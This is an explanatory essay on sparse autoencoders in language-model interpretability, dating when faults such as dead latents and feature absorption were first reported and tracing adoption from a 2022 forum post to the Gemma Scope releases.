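# When the Faults of Sparse Autoencoders Were First Reported, and How Far Adoption Had Gone by Then

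## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and what counts as a first report?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one, such as a language model, to study it. It takes the numbers that pass through one layer of the larger network, turns them into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, and rebuilds the original numbers from the few nonzero entries. If the method works, each entry in the long list stands for one thing a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or the language of court cases. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. From 2023 it became one of the field's central tools, and over the same years researchers found faults in it. To date those findings, we need to know roughly how an SAE works and decide what counts as a finding.

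### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In many layers each number corresponds to one neuron, but studying the model neuron by neuron mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Its example from image recognition is a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

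One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input that the network encodes) than it has neurons. Each feature would have its own direction, meaning a combination of neurons. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, so any further directions must overlap with some of these, and a strong signal along one direction leaks into the directions it overlaps with. The leakage does little harm when only a few features are present at a time.

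Two neurons and three features are enough to show this. The features can point to the corners of an equilateral triangle: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three features and takes the value −0.5 for both B and C, so its value alone can't distinguish B from C. The three directions are still quite distinct.

Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by building networks in which features could not overlap, but they gave up this approach. They trained models so sparse that only one neuron fired at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly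 among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training favours the mixed neuron because its loss is lower.

The remaining option was to separate the features after training. Mathematicians already called this task sparse dictionary learning. Given many vectors, the task is to find a large set of directions, called the dictionary, such that each vector is approximately a sum of only a few of them. A long list of feature strengths generally can't be recovered from a short list of activations, because too many long lists would fit. Assuming that nearly all the strengths are zero makes the problem solvable.

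### One vector, encoded and rebuilt

An SAE approaches this with a single hidden layer. Write x for the activations at one token. The encoder is a matrix E with a bias b, the decoder a matrix D with a bias c, and in the version that Bricken and colleagues used the two steps are

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = D f + c

ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero. The entries of f are the latents, x̂ is the reconstruction, and each column of D is the dictionary direction that belongs to one latent. (Early papers call latents "features" or "neurons", which blurs the difference between what the SAE has learned and what the model represents.) Training adjusts E, D and the biases to make the following loss small, on average over a great many tokens:

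loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared term measures the reconstruction error. The other term, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activity of the latents, and λ sets its weight. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

Suppose the autoencoder for the triangle has zero biases and uses the three feature directions as both the rows of E and the columns of D. If feature A is present with strength 2, then x = (2, 0). Multiplying x by E gives 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the two negative numbers, which were only leakage, to zero, leaving f = (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), which reconstructs x exactly from one active latent.

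If A and B are both present with strength 2, the activations are (1, 1.73), the latents are (1, 1, 0), and the reconstruction is (0.5, 0.87). The right two latents are active, but at half their proper strength. This error arises when features with overlapping directions occur together, and a better encoder can reduce it. Bricken and colleagues found that where dictionary directions lay close together, training had tilted the matching encoder directions further apart.

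The L1 penalty also means that the lowest loss comes from a slightly wrong reconstruction. With λ = 1, reconstructing (2, 0) perfectly gives an error of 0 and a penalty of 2, for a loss of 2. An encoder bias of −0.5 would lower the active latent to 1.5, giving an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 1.5, for a loss of 1.75.

Designs differ in detail. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) encoded with one matrix and decoded with its transpose. They and Bricken's group both fixed the length of the dictionary directions. Otherwise, training could lower the sparsity penalty just by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to match.

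In the triangle example, the right directions were there from the start. A real SAE has to find them, but its loss has terms only for accuracy and sparsity. The first encouraging evidence that these two terms might be enough came from *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture posted online in December 2022. They made artificial activations from known directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions, and trained SAEs on them. To their slight surprise, the decoder recovered the original directions across an almost tenfold range of sparsity penalties. On a small language model, their diagnostic plots looked quite different, and they could not tell whether they had found the model's features.

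Nobody has a list of the correct features of a real model to check an SAE against. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working and found none that satisfied them, so they used a mix of inspection, reconstruction error, toy models and counts of how often latents fire. An SAE can score well on the loss it is trained to minimize and still misdescribe the model, which is a large part of why the faults of SAEs became known piecemeal.

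### Five faults

Splicing is a way to test an SAE without interpreting its latents. Researchers run the model up to the chosen layer, replace the activations there with the SAE's reconstruction, and run the remaining layers on that reconstruction. If the model's predictions get worse, the reconstruction has lost something that the later layers were using.

A dead latent is one that never activates over a large sample of data. It usually stays dead, because ReLU passes no training signal back through a unit whose output is zero. The dictionary therefore has fewer working latents than it was built with.

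When an SAE's reconstruction is spliced into the model in place of the original activations, the model predicts text less well, so its loss rises. The reconstruction error in the SAE's training loss does not measure this rise directly, because a small error in an important direction may matter more than a large one elsewhere.

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent from a smaller dictionary. For example, latents for algebra and geometry may replace a single latent for mathematics. The list of "features" therefore depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

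Feature absorption occurs when a general latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent has taken over. For example, a latent for animals might fire on cats, horses and birds but not on dogs, because a separate latent fires on dogs. Anyone who trusted the label "animals" would miss the dogs.

Dark matter is the part of the activations that SAEs leave unexplained. Any approximation leaves some error, but the error counts as a separate fault if it has structure, which random noise would not have.

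### Four grades of report

Most of these faults have more than one possible first-report date, so the dates below come in four grades. A fault is *observed* when an author describes the effect in public, even if only in passing or as something harmless. It is *measured* when someone reports how often or how strongly it occurs. It is *named* when someone gives it a term that others can search for and cite. It is *explained* when someone shows what causes it by experiment or proof, not just by a plausible guess.

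The grades need not come in that order, and they matter to different people. A passing observation helps only someone reading the paper closely, and perhaps only someone who already suspects a fault. A research manager can use a measurement to judge whether the problem is large enough to change a plan. Once the fault has a name, people who never read the original paper can hear about it. Until there is an explanation, it is hard to know whether a bigger dictionary or a different penalty will fix the problem.

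Different definitions of a first report can give dates far apart, as absorption shows. In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues noticed that a latent for Arabic script failed on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and that another Arabic-script latent fired in exactly those places. They interpreted this as several latents jointly representing the script. Nearly a year later, on 22 September 2024, the first version of *A is for Absorption*, by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), gave such gaps a name. The paper acknowledged that Olah and colleagues had already looked briefly, in 2024, at recall (the share of true cases on which a latent fires) and had found it lower than one would naively expect, for reasons that remained poorly understood. The follow-up post *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs* said that the researchers had so far only hypothesised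 that absorption came from features occurring together. They then built artificial cases in which they could control how often that happened.

Absorption was known at the start of 2024 by the standard of observation, but not by the other three. Even by that standard, the evidence is rather weak. It takes hindsight to pick the Arabic prefix out of a very long paper and see a defect there, and two latents that divide a script between them could also be ordinary splitting. When a date rests on an observation of this kind, it matters whether the authors saw a problem.

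### What a publication date can miss

A publication date shows the latest time by which somebody knew of a fault, and some people usually knew earlier. This happened with the too-small answer in the worked example above. After the two 2023 papers had appeared, a co-author of the Conjecture post wrote in a comment that the L1 penalty should make latents undershoot systematically, and that people had seen this happen "in private correspondence". A reader replied with the same arithmetic, a target of 2 and a best guess of 1.5, and said that it had changed their mind about the penalty. Anthropic's group also discussed preliminary results with outside researchers before it published, and one of them, Neel Nanda, had a replication ready to appear alongside the paper. People in this circle knew earlier than the public dates suggest, but the public record mostly doesn't show how much earlier.

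Much of the early work also appeared as posts on forums for AI safety researchers, which differ from papers. The Conjecture post, for example, carries a notice that it is unpolished and its results are incomplete. Specialists saw warnings in such posts quickly, but university departments and funders may not have seen them, although Cunningham's group and Bricken's both cite the Conjecture post. Readers also took up results more readily than caveats. The Conjecture post offered "very weak, tentative" evidence that a model with activations 256 numbers wide held over 100,000 features. One of its authors later regretted giving the figure, because many people seemed to have read too much into it despite the hedging.

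Papers also change after their first date. *A is for Absorption* went through four versions in its first eight days. It now claims in its abstract to show that optimising for sparsity causes absorption whenever features form a hierarchy, but a follow-up by the same authors describes the cause as unproven in the original work. Dating the explanation in the current abstract to September 2024 would therefore be too early. The first version of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, from September 2023, has a full section on erasing gender information from a model, which was later dropped from the main text. A claim can be dated only to the earliest version that contains it, so dating a claim in a revised paper means reading the first version.

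## When and how widely were sparse autoencoders adopted?

A warning about a method is most useful before people have spent much on it, so to judge how timely the reports of SAE faults were, we need to know who was using SAEs at each date and how much they were spending. The large projects are easy to date, and the companies behind them published the projects' sizes and, in one case, costs. Smaller projects are less well documented, and much of the record is on forums.

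### From one forum post to two papers

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published their post in mid-December 2022; a forum digest for the week of 12 to 18 December links to it. They released it quickly so that others could start extracting features from networks. They thanked Trenton Bricken, later the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, among others, for comments.

Other people took about six months to repeat the work in public. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so outside researchers rebuilt the experiment on artificial data and shared their own code on 2 June 2023. Bricken, then at Anthropic, had also replicated the result on artificial data by early June. A replication on small language models followed on 16 June. In July, one forum post tentatively reported more than 600 monosemantic features in a small language model, and another reported that sparse coding beat the alternatives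 when a language model did the interpreting.

Cunningham and colleagues published their SAE paper in September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published theirs on 4 October. The Anthropic group had first tried several classic dictionary-learning algorithms, and chose SAEs partly because they can handle very large datasets. The group also made the method easy to copy by letting readers browse the latents of 90 trained dictionaries and giving advice on training in an appendix. Three days after Anthropic's paper came out, another group posted a comparison of Anthropic's dictionaries with its own.

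The Conjecture post probably sped all this up only slightly. One co-author, who later supervised the work of Cunningham and colleagues, guessed that it had saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months. *Toy Models of Superposition*, an earlier paper from Anthropic, had already listed dictionary learning as one of three ways to deal with superposition, and that paper prompted the work outside Anthropic. Without the post, the main events of 2023 might have happened slightly later, but a delay of a year seems unlikely.

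### A count of forum links

The forum that hosts the Conjecture post keeps a dated list of later posts that link to it, which gives a rough count over time. The figures below cover 24 posts, excluding comments and counting posts published on two forums once.

| Period | Posts linking to the Conjecture post | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2022 | 1 | A weekly digest |
| January to March 2023 | 3 | A review of progress in AI alignment |
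| April to June 2023 | 6 | Two replications and Conjecture's own update |
| July to September 2023 | 6 | A study of OpenAI's speech model Whisper |
| October to December 2023 | 3 | The comparison with Anthropic's dictionaries |
| January to March 2024 | 2 | A test on a model that plays the board game Othello |
| 1 to 19 April 2024 | 3 | A progress update from Google DeepMind |

Interest in SAEs almost certainly did not peak in the middle of 2023 and then fall by half, as the link counts suggest. From October 2023, writers could cite the two papers instead of the older post, so fewer links to the post need not mean fewer people using the method. The list also misses academic papers that never appeared on a forum, and it ends before the largest projects came out.

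The earlier part of the series is more informative. Until March 2023, most of the linking posts were general surveys of AI safety work. From the end of April, most reported or explained experiments with SAEs. Even then, there were fewer separate groups than posts. Bricken and colleagues describe the interim reports of that period as culminating in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which suggests that several of the reports belonged to a single line of work.

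A few of the links have nothing to do with experiments. One comes from a critique of Conjecture as an organisation, and another from a job advertisement dated 4 August 2023 by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that was hiring interpretability researchers and engineers. The advertisement is an early sign of salaries going into this area, though it doesn't show how much of their time the new staff spent on SAEs.

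### Shared tools and weights

Training an SAE from scratch requires a pipeline for collecting activations, a lot of computing and some luck with the settings. Shared software and ready-made SAEs let people skip most of this. The researcher Joseph Bloom released a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, an old and freely available language model from OpenAI, and started SAELens, a software library for training SAEs and loading ones trained by others. The download page for a much later Google release, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, still includes instructions for SAELens, with Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs as the example.

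Neuronpedia is a website where users can look up a latent and see the passages of text that activate it. It existed by July 2023, when a commenter on a forum post about it linked to the Conjecture work. In March 2024 its founder Johnny Lin and Bloom announced it as a platform for speeding up SAE research. The date comes from the reference list of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). By March 2024 there were evidently enough SAE researchers to make a shared platform worth building.

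Three months later, Gorton (2024) applied the method outside language models. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* has a single author, from the small San Francisco firm Cellware Labs. InceptionV1 is an image-recognition network that was the focus of much early work in mechanistic interpretability. Researchers had found neurons in it that respond to curves at particular angles, but some angles had no such neuron. Gorton trained SAEs on 5 billion activations and found latents for several of the missing angles. She had to save compute, for example by sampling strong activations more often than the weak ones that image backgrounds produce. One such project is little evidence of how many others there were, but it shows that by mid-2024 a lone author could follow Anthropic's published training advice and get usable results on a different kind of model.

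### The laboratory runs of 2024

At the start of 2024, the best-known SAE results still came from very small models. DeepMind's interpretability team was the first to move to larger ones. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues trained SAEs on models of up to 7 billion parameters, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents and comparison dictionaries 50% larger. Their paper, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 but was circulating by June, when researchers at OpenAI cited it.

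Anthropic took a much larger step on 21 May 2024, when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) published *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model, using the exact version that customers had at the time. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on activations from halfway through the model. The largest dictionary had 256 times as many latents as the largest one from the previous October, although about two thirds of its latents were dead. Anthropic withheld the model's size for safety and competitive reasons, so outsiders can't calculate how large the dictionary was relative to the model.

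According to Templeton and colleagues, a major concern in October 2023 was that SAEs might not scale to state-of-the-art models and so might never contribute to AI safety in practice. Scaling them up then became a major priority for Anthropic's interpretability team. Anthropic's commitment therefore began well before May 2024, when the paper made the results public.

OpenAI followed in June with *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). Its Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of future, more capable systems, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, taken from a layer five sixths of the way through the model. When the SAE's output replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. Outsiders could not train SAEs on GPT-4 themselves,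 but OpenAI released its code, a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, and a viewer for the GPT-4 SAE's latents.

On 31 July 2024, DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for other people to use. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) described it in a technical report of the same name in August. Anthropic and OpenAI had each studied one layer of a private model. Gemma Scope covered every layer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B (about 2 and 9 billion parameters), and three layers of the 27-billion-parameter version.

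DeepMind trained SAEs at three places in each layer of both models, with two dictionary sizes at each place. The smaller model has 26 layers and the larger has 42, which gives (26 + 42) × 3 × 2 = 408 SAEs. A few extra dictionaries had up to about a million latents. DeepMind also trained several versions of each SAE with different numbers of active latents, so the full release holds more than 2,000 SAEs.

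The laboratories trained different kinds of SAE. Anthropic kept the L1 penalty, but OpenAI and DeepMind had moved away from it because it makes latent values too small. OpenAI used TopK, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. DeepMind used JumpReLU, which keeps each latent that exceeds its own threshold. If an encoder produces the values 3, 0.5 and 0.2, TopK with k = 1 keeps only the 3, while JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.4 keeps the 3 and the 0.5. Neither rule shrinks the values it keeps. A fault reported in one design may or may not occur in the others.

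### What the runs cost

A single SAE of moderate size is not very expensive for a large company to train. Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 activation vectors in 45 milliseconds when training a dictionary of 131,000 latents on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours.

Covering a whole model takes far more computing. The 9-billion-parameter model needed 126 dictionaries of this size, one for each place in each layer. Training them all at a single level of sparsity would take one group of eight chips about four months. The team put the total at more than 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's flagship model of 2020. In its announcement of the release, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the company instead compared the total with the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B, and put it at about 15%.

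Storage was another obstacle, because researchers train SAEs on activations, which take up much more space than the text that produced them. For one place in one layer of the 9B model, the activations for 8 billion tokens filled about 100 tebibytes of disk. The whole project saved about 20 pebibytes, which Google DeepMind compared to a million copies of English Wikipedia. Recomputing the activations for every training run would have cost even more, since the team estimated that storing them for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. Few universities could have afforded either. Lieberum and colleagues said the cost of a comprehensive suite of SAEs had limited research outside industry, and that they published one for this reason.

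Larger dictionaries also need more training data, so the compute needed to train them grows faster than their size. Gao and colleagues found that, for GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training a dictionary grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. At that rate, a dictionary ten times larger needs about 4.5 times as many tokens. Templeton and colleagues note that compute scales with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so it would rise about 45-fold. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

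In a Conjecture post in December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge warned that applying SAEs to the largest models might cost more than training the models, if their tentative estimate of the number of features was right. Gemma Scope cost much less than that, but it isn't a fair test of the warning, because the saving came partly from using dictionaries that were mostly much smaller than the estimate implied. The estimate implied about 390 features for every number in the activations. DeepMind's storage figures imply that activations in the 9B model are roughly 3,500 numbers wide, so the same ratio would require more than a million latents at every place in every layer. DeepMind trained dictionaries of about a million latents at only three layers of that model.

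### 2025 and 2026

Google, at least, kept investing in SAEs after the first wave. On 19 December 2025 it announced Gemma Scope's successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers all five sizes of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first release, and training more than 1 trillion parameters. To Google's knowledge, it was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory. Some months earlier, DeepMind's interpretability team had lowered the priority of its own SAE research.

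These totals include transcoders as well as SAEs. Transcoders resemble SAEs but predict the output of part of a layer from its input. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), lists SAE dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents at every layer, and larger ones of up to a million at four layers of each model. The largest dictionary is no bigger than in the first release. Most of the growth came from covering more layers of bigger models and from the newer kinds of tool.

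McDougall and colleagues presented the release as a response to a surge of recent work with SAEs. They had reason to see demand for their own tool, but there is some independent support. Google DeepMind pointed to studies of hallucination, secrets that a model knows and safer training methods that had built on the first Gemma Scope. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* page put the new dictionaries online, with the last uploads due by 26 January 2026. In May 2026, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) still introduced SAEs as a scalable way to resolve superposition and covered them and Gemma Scope 2 in a background section. These examples show that people were still using SAEs in 2026, but not whether the number of users was growing or shrinking.

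The table sets the main releases side by side.

| Date | Source | Model studied | Largest dictionary (latents) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | A one-layer language model | 131,072 | The model's only layer |
| May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | About 34 million | One layer |
| June 2024 | Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | One layer |
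| July 2024 | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | About 1 million | Every layer of the two smaller models |
| December 2025 | McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | About 1 million | Every layer of all five models |

### Three thresholds for major investment

"Major investment" can mean researchers' time, a company's computing budget or infrastructure that a whole field relies on. SAEs received each kind at a different date, so whether a warning came early can depend on which kind is meant.

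Many independent researchers began working on SAEs in October 2023. By then, two substantial papers on the method had been published, along with advice on training and a large set of results that anyone could inspect. This is the least certain of the three dates. Some outsiders had started by June 2023, and the forum links show no jump in October. March 2024, when Neuronpedia became a platform for SAE research, could also be a reasonable choice. October is better for judging warnings, because a newcomer who took up SAEs that autumn could have read anything already published about their faults before committing months of work.

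Training at production scale became public in May and June 2024, with the work on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The publication dates are exact, but the decisions to train at this scale came earlier. Anthropic's team had been working towards its run since the previous autumn. A fault first reported in April 2024 would therefore count as a warning before the threshold, even though the report came too late to affect the decision to begin.

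Adoption reached the third threshold, large public suites with commercial money behind them, on 31 July 2024, when DeepMind released Gemma Scope. The money was Google's own spending on chips, storage and staff. Start-ups that sell interpretability tools have also raised funds, but a funding round counts here only if the company or its investors tied the money to SAEs. From this date, faults in SAEs could also affect people who had never trained one, because anyone who downloaded an SAE from Gemma Scope inherited DeepMind's choices of dictionary size, sparsity and training rule, and any errors those choices had produced.

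## When were dead latents first reported?

Researchers counted dead latents in some of the first SAEs they trained on artificial data. In December 2022, *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* described units that never fired and showed when they appeared, but the researchers took them as a helpful sign that a dictionary had grown large enough. In the autumn of 2023, the two papers that brought many newcomers to the method were the first to report dead latents as a fault.

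### Why a dead latent stays dead

Training changes a weight only if a small change in that weight would alter the loss. If a latent's value before ReLU is negative for every input, small changes to its encoder weights leave its output at zero and the loss unchanged. The latent's dictionary direction gets no training signal either, because the decoder multiplies that direction by zero.

In the earlier example of three features arranged in a triangle, suppose the bias of the latent for feature A has fallen to −3. If A's strength never exceeds 2, the value before ReLU is at most 2 − 3 = −1. The latent's direction is exactly right, but it never fires, and its own weights have stopped changing.

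The L1 penalty can make latents go dead. Each time a latent fires, the penalty lowers its bias slightly, however useful the latent is. If the latent has a good direction, the reconstruction loss also pushes the bias up, because the reconstruction would be worse without that latent. A latent that doesn't yet have a useful direction may get only the downward push.

In some designs, dead latents can become active again. The SAEs of Bricken and colleagues subtract a shared bias from the activations before encoding them. Live latents keep training that bias, and a change in it can lift a dead latent above zero. The SAEs in the Conjecture post had no shared bias.

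### Dead units as a guide to dictionary size

The Conjecture researchers called dead neurons a classic problem with ReLU, so both the fault and its name came from earlier work on neural networks. They counted a latent as dead if it had not fired in a set number of the most recent training batches. In their artificial data, where they knew the true number of features, dead latents appeared when the dictionary was too large or the L1 penalty too strong. Latents almost never died when the dictionary had no more of them than there were features.

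This suggested a way to choose settings for a real model, whose true features are unknown. Once every feature has a latent, any further latent is useless, and the penalty should kill it. In the artificial data, the largest dictionary with the strongest penalty that still had no dead units was among the settings that best recovered the true features. The authors therefore proposed the appearance of dead units as one of three signs that the settings were right.

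They then tried it on a six-layer language model and found no dead units, even in their largest dictionaries. If the rule held, those dictionaries were still too small, which was part of the reason they tentatively estimated that the model had more than 100,000 features. They also considered other explanations, such as noise in the data or unfinished training.

Sharkey later strongly suspected that the language-model SAEs were undertrained. He also regretted dividing the L1 penalty by the number of latents, which meant that a dictionary 100 times larger penalized each latent one hundredth as much. In the artificial data, larger dictionaries had needed stronger penalties. The absence of dead latents may therefore have been due more to a weak penalty and short training than to an abundance of features.

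By the standards used here, a December 2022 post observed, measured and named dead latents, but only in artificial data and not as a defect. Someone reading it at the time would have learned that dead latents could occur, but not that they might take up much of a dictionary trained on a real model. The results from the one real model in the post suggested otherwise.

### Two papers in the autumn of 2023

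Cunningham and colleagues got their main results from the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. An appendix to the revised paper describes "mixed success" with the MLP layers, the parts of the model that contain its neurons. Except in the early layers, the SAEs learned many latents that never fired anywhere in the corpus. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as the layer had neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to interpret automatically.

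That outcome defeats the purpose of the larger dictionary, which is to give each feature in superposition its own latent. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and fewer than half of 2,000 latents work, the SAE has fewer working latents than the layer has neurons. According to the main text, the training method also could not reliably learn dictionaries larger than the layer itself for the middle MLP layers. Using separate matrices for the encoder and decoder kept more latents alive.

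However, the automatic test skipped any latent whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of 50,000 text fragments, each 64 tokens long, so a latent could be alive and fire occasionally without counting as "active enough". The appendix also gives the figure as an example, without a table of counts.

Bricken and colleagues gave exact counts on 4 October 2023. Of the 4,096 latents in the dictionary they studied most closely, 168 were dead, meaning they fired on none of 100 million examples. Another 292 "ultralow density" latents fired on fewer than one example in a million and had other unusual properties. Bricken and colleagues excluded both groups, about 11% of the dictionary, from their later analyses, so their finding that the typical latent is interpretable applies to the other 3,636.

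Ultralow-density latents, which fire very rarely, are a reason not to rely on the dead count alone. When Bricken and colleagues plotted how often latents fired, many dictionaries showed two clusters. In one dictionary, the clusters centred on about one token in 10 million and one in 100,000. Almost all the latents in the more active cluster were interpretable, but almost none in the other were. With longer training, more of the rarely firing latents died, and the group described these latents as "de facto dead". They thought the rarely firing cluster was an artefact of SAE training and not a property of the language model.

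Neel Nanda's replication, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, showed that the dead count could be misleading. It found no dead latents, but more than half of its latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. That threshold is 100 times looser than Anthropic's, so the two shares aren't directly comparable. The encoder weights of nearly all these rare latents pointed in the same direction, and on one input 95% of the rare latents fired together. When Nanda trained another SAE to avoid that direction, a new cluster formed around a different one.

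In February 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team reported on its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that it had worked out why the rare latents were so similar. The team concluded that the cluster seemed to come from the L1 penalty killing latents before they learned a useful direction, which it called a constant struggle in training SAEs.

### Resampling

The October 2023 paper came with a repair. Bricken and colleagues stopped at training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 to give dead latents a new start. Each time they did the following:

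1. They listed the latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 102 million activation vectors.
2. They measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead latent they drew one of these inputs, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss. An input with three times the loss of another was nine times as likely to be drawn.
4. They pointed the latent's dictionary direction at that input. They pointed its encoder weights the same way but made them small, at a fifth of the average length for live latents, and set its bias to zero.
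5. They cleared the optimiser's record of past updates for the weights they had changed.

The new latent thus starts where the SAE does worst, and its small encoder weights keep it from disturbing the others. Resampling lowered the loss and produced more latents in the interpretable cluster than doing nothing or restarting dead latents at random. It also caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training collapsed if the team did it too often. The team last resampled a tenth of the way through a run of 1 million steps, so latents that died later were not resampled. Bricken and colleagues did not report what share of latents died without resampling, so readers can't tell from the 168 dead latents how many resampling saved.

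### Ghost gradients, and Anthropic's 2024 dictionaries

The January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) introduced ghost gradients, a repair that works throughout training. For dead latents only, it replaces ReLU with a function that still has a slope when its input is negative, so the training signal can reach them. It trains those latents to predict the part of the activations that the live ones failed to reconstruct.

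Ghost gradients proved hard to assess. The February update on the Transformer Circuits Thread disclosed a bug that had marked every latent as dead at the start of training. In *Browse these SAE Features on Neuronpedia*, a second team, working on open SAEs for GPT-2, first credited ghost gradients with leaving very few dead latents, which had allowed it to use a smaller dictionary and less data. The team later added that its own code had been faulty and that shrinking the dictionary could also have reduced the number of dead latents. Another replication found that ghost gradients did worse than resampling.

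By April 2024 Anthropic's team used neither repair, explaining on the Transformer Circuits Thread that less than 1% of its latents were dead at the end of training. A month later, Templeton and colleagues reported much higher shares of dead latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries.

| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Live latents (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | About 2% | About 1.0 million |
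| 4,194,304 | About 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | About 65% | About 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. The training method had worked well at moderate sizes, but it left most of the latents in the largest dictionary dead. Templeton and colleagues cite the April update for this method, so these runs probably did not use resampling or ghost gradients. The researchers expected that better training could reduce the number of dead latents.

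Part of the difference from the 2023 count may come from how dead latents were defined. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, a tenth of the sample that Bricken and colleagues used. A latent that fires at random, on average once in 10 million tokens, has a 37% chance of appearing dead in the smaller sample and almost no chance in the larger one. Some of the 65% may therefore have fired extremely rarely rather than never, although such latents would have been of little use.

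### The auxiliary loss

Gao and colleagues named dead latents in their abstract as one obstacle to studying how SAEs behave at larger sizes. Their TopK design, which keeps only the k largest latents, built on an autoencoder that Makhzani and Frey published in 2013. TopK removes the L1 penalty but adds another way for latents to die, because a latent can have a positive value on many inputs and still never rank among the top k.

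Their repair adds a second term to the training loss. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) sets out the formula. The main SAE leaves an error e = x − x̂. The dead latents with the largest encoder values then produce their own reconstruction of that error, ê, and training also tries to reduce

‖e − ê‖²

For example, if the activations are (2, 0) and the main SAE returns (1.5, 0), the dead latents learn to produce the missing (0.5, 0). The extra term usually has a small weight. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) gives it a weight of 1/32 and uses up to 256 dead latents at a time. At the checkpoints it records, no run had more than 3 dead latents out of 16,384.

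Anthropic's team described the auxiliary loss on the Transformer Circuits Thread as a variant of ghost gradients, and both methods train dead latents on the remaining error. Unlike ghost gradients, the auxiliary loss keeps ReLU, so it sends no training signal to a latent whose value before ReLU is negative on every input.

Two recent papers give the before-and-after figures that the early reports lack. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs on embeddings from Google's Gemini, which are lists of numbers that represent whole texts. With 64 active latents per text and no auxiliary loss, 2,713 of 9,216 latents (29%) were dead. Adding the loss cut this to 38 on average, though the three runs varied widely. Without the loss, raising the number of active latents to 256 cut the dead share to 4%.

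*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared training with and without the auxiliary loss on Qwen3-8B, an open language model with about 8 billion parameters. Between 61% and 83% of latents were dead without the loss, depending on the layer, and almost none were dead with it, although the two sets of runs may differ in other settings. The paper describes this loss or an equivalent as part of every major public training recipe its authors know of. A near-zero dead count has therefore become normal for SAEs on language models, but it depends on continual correction during training.

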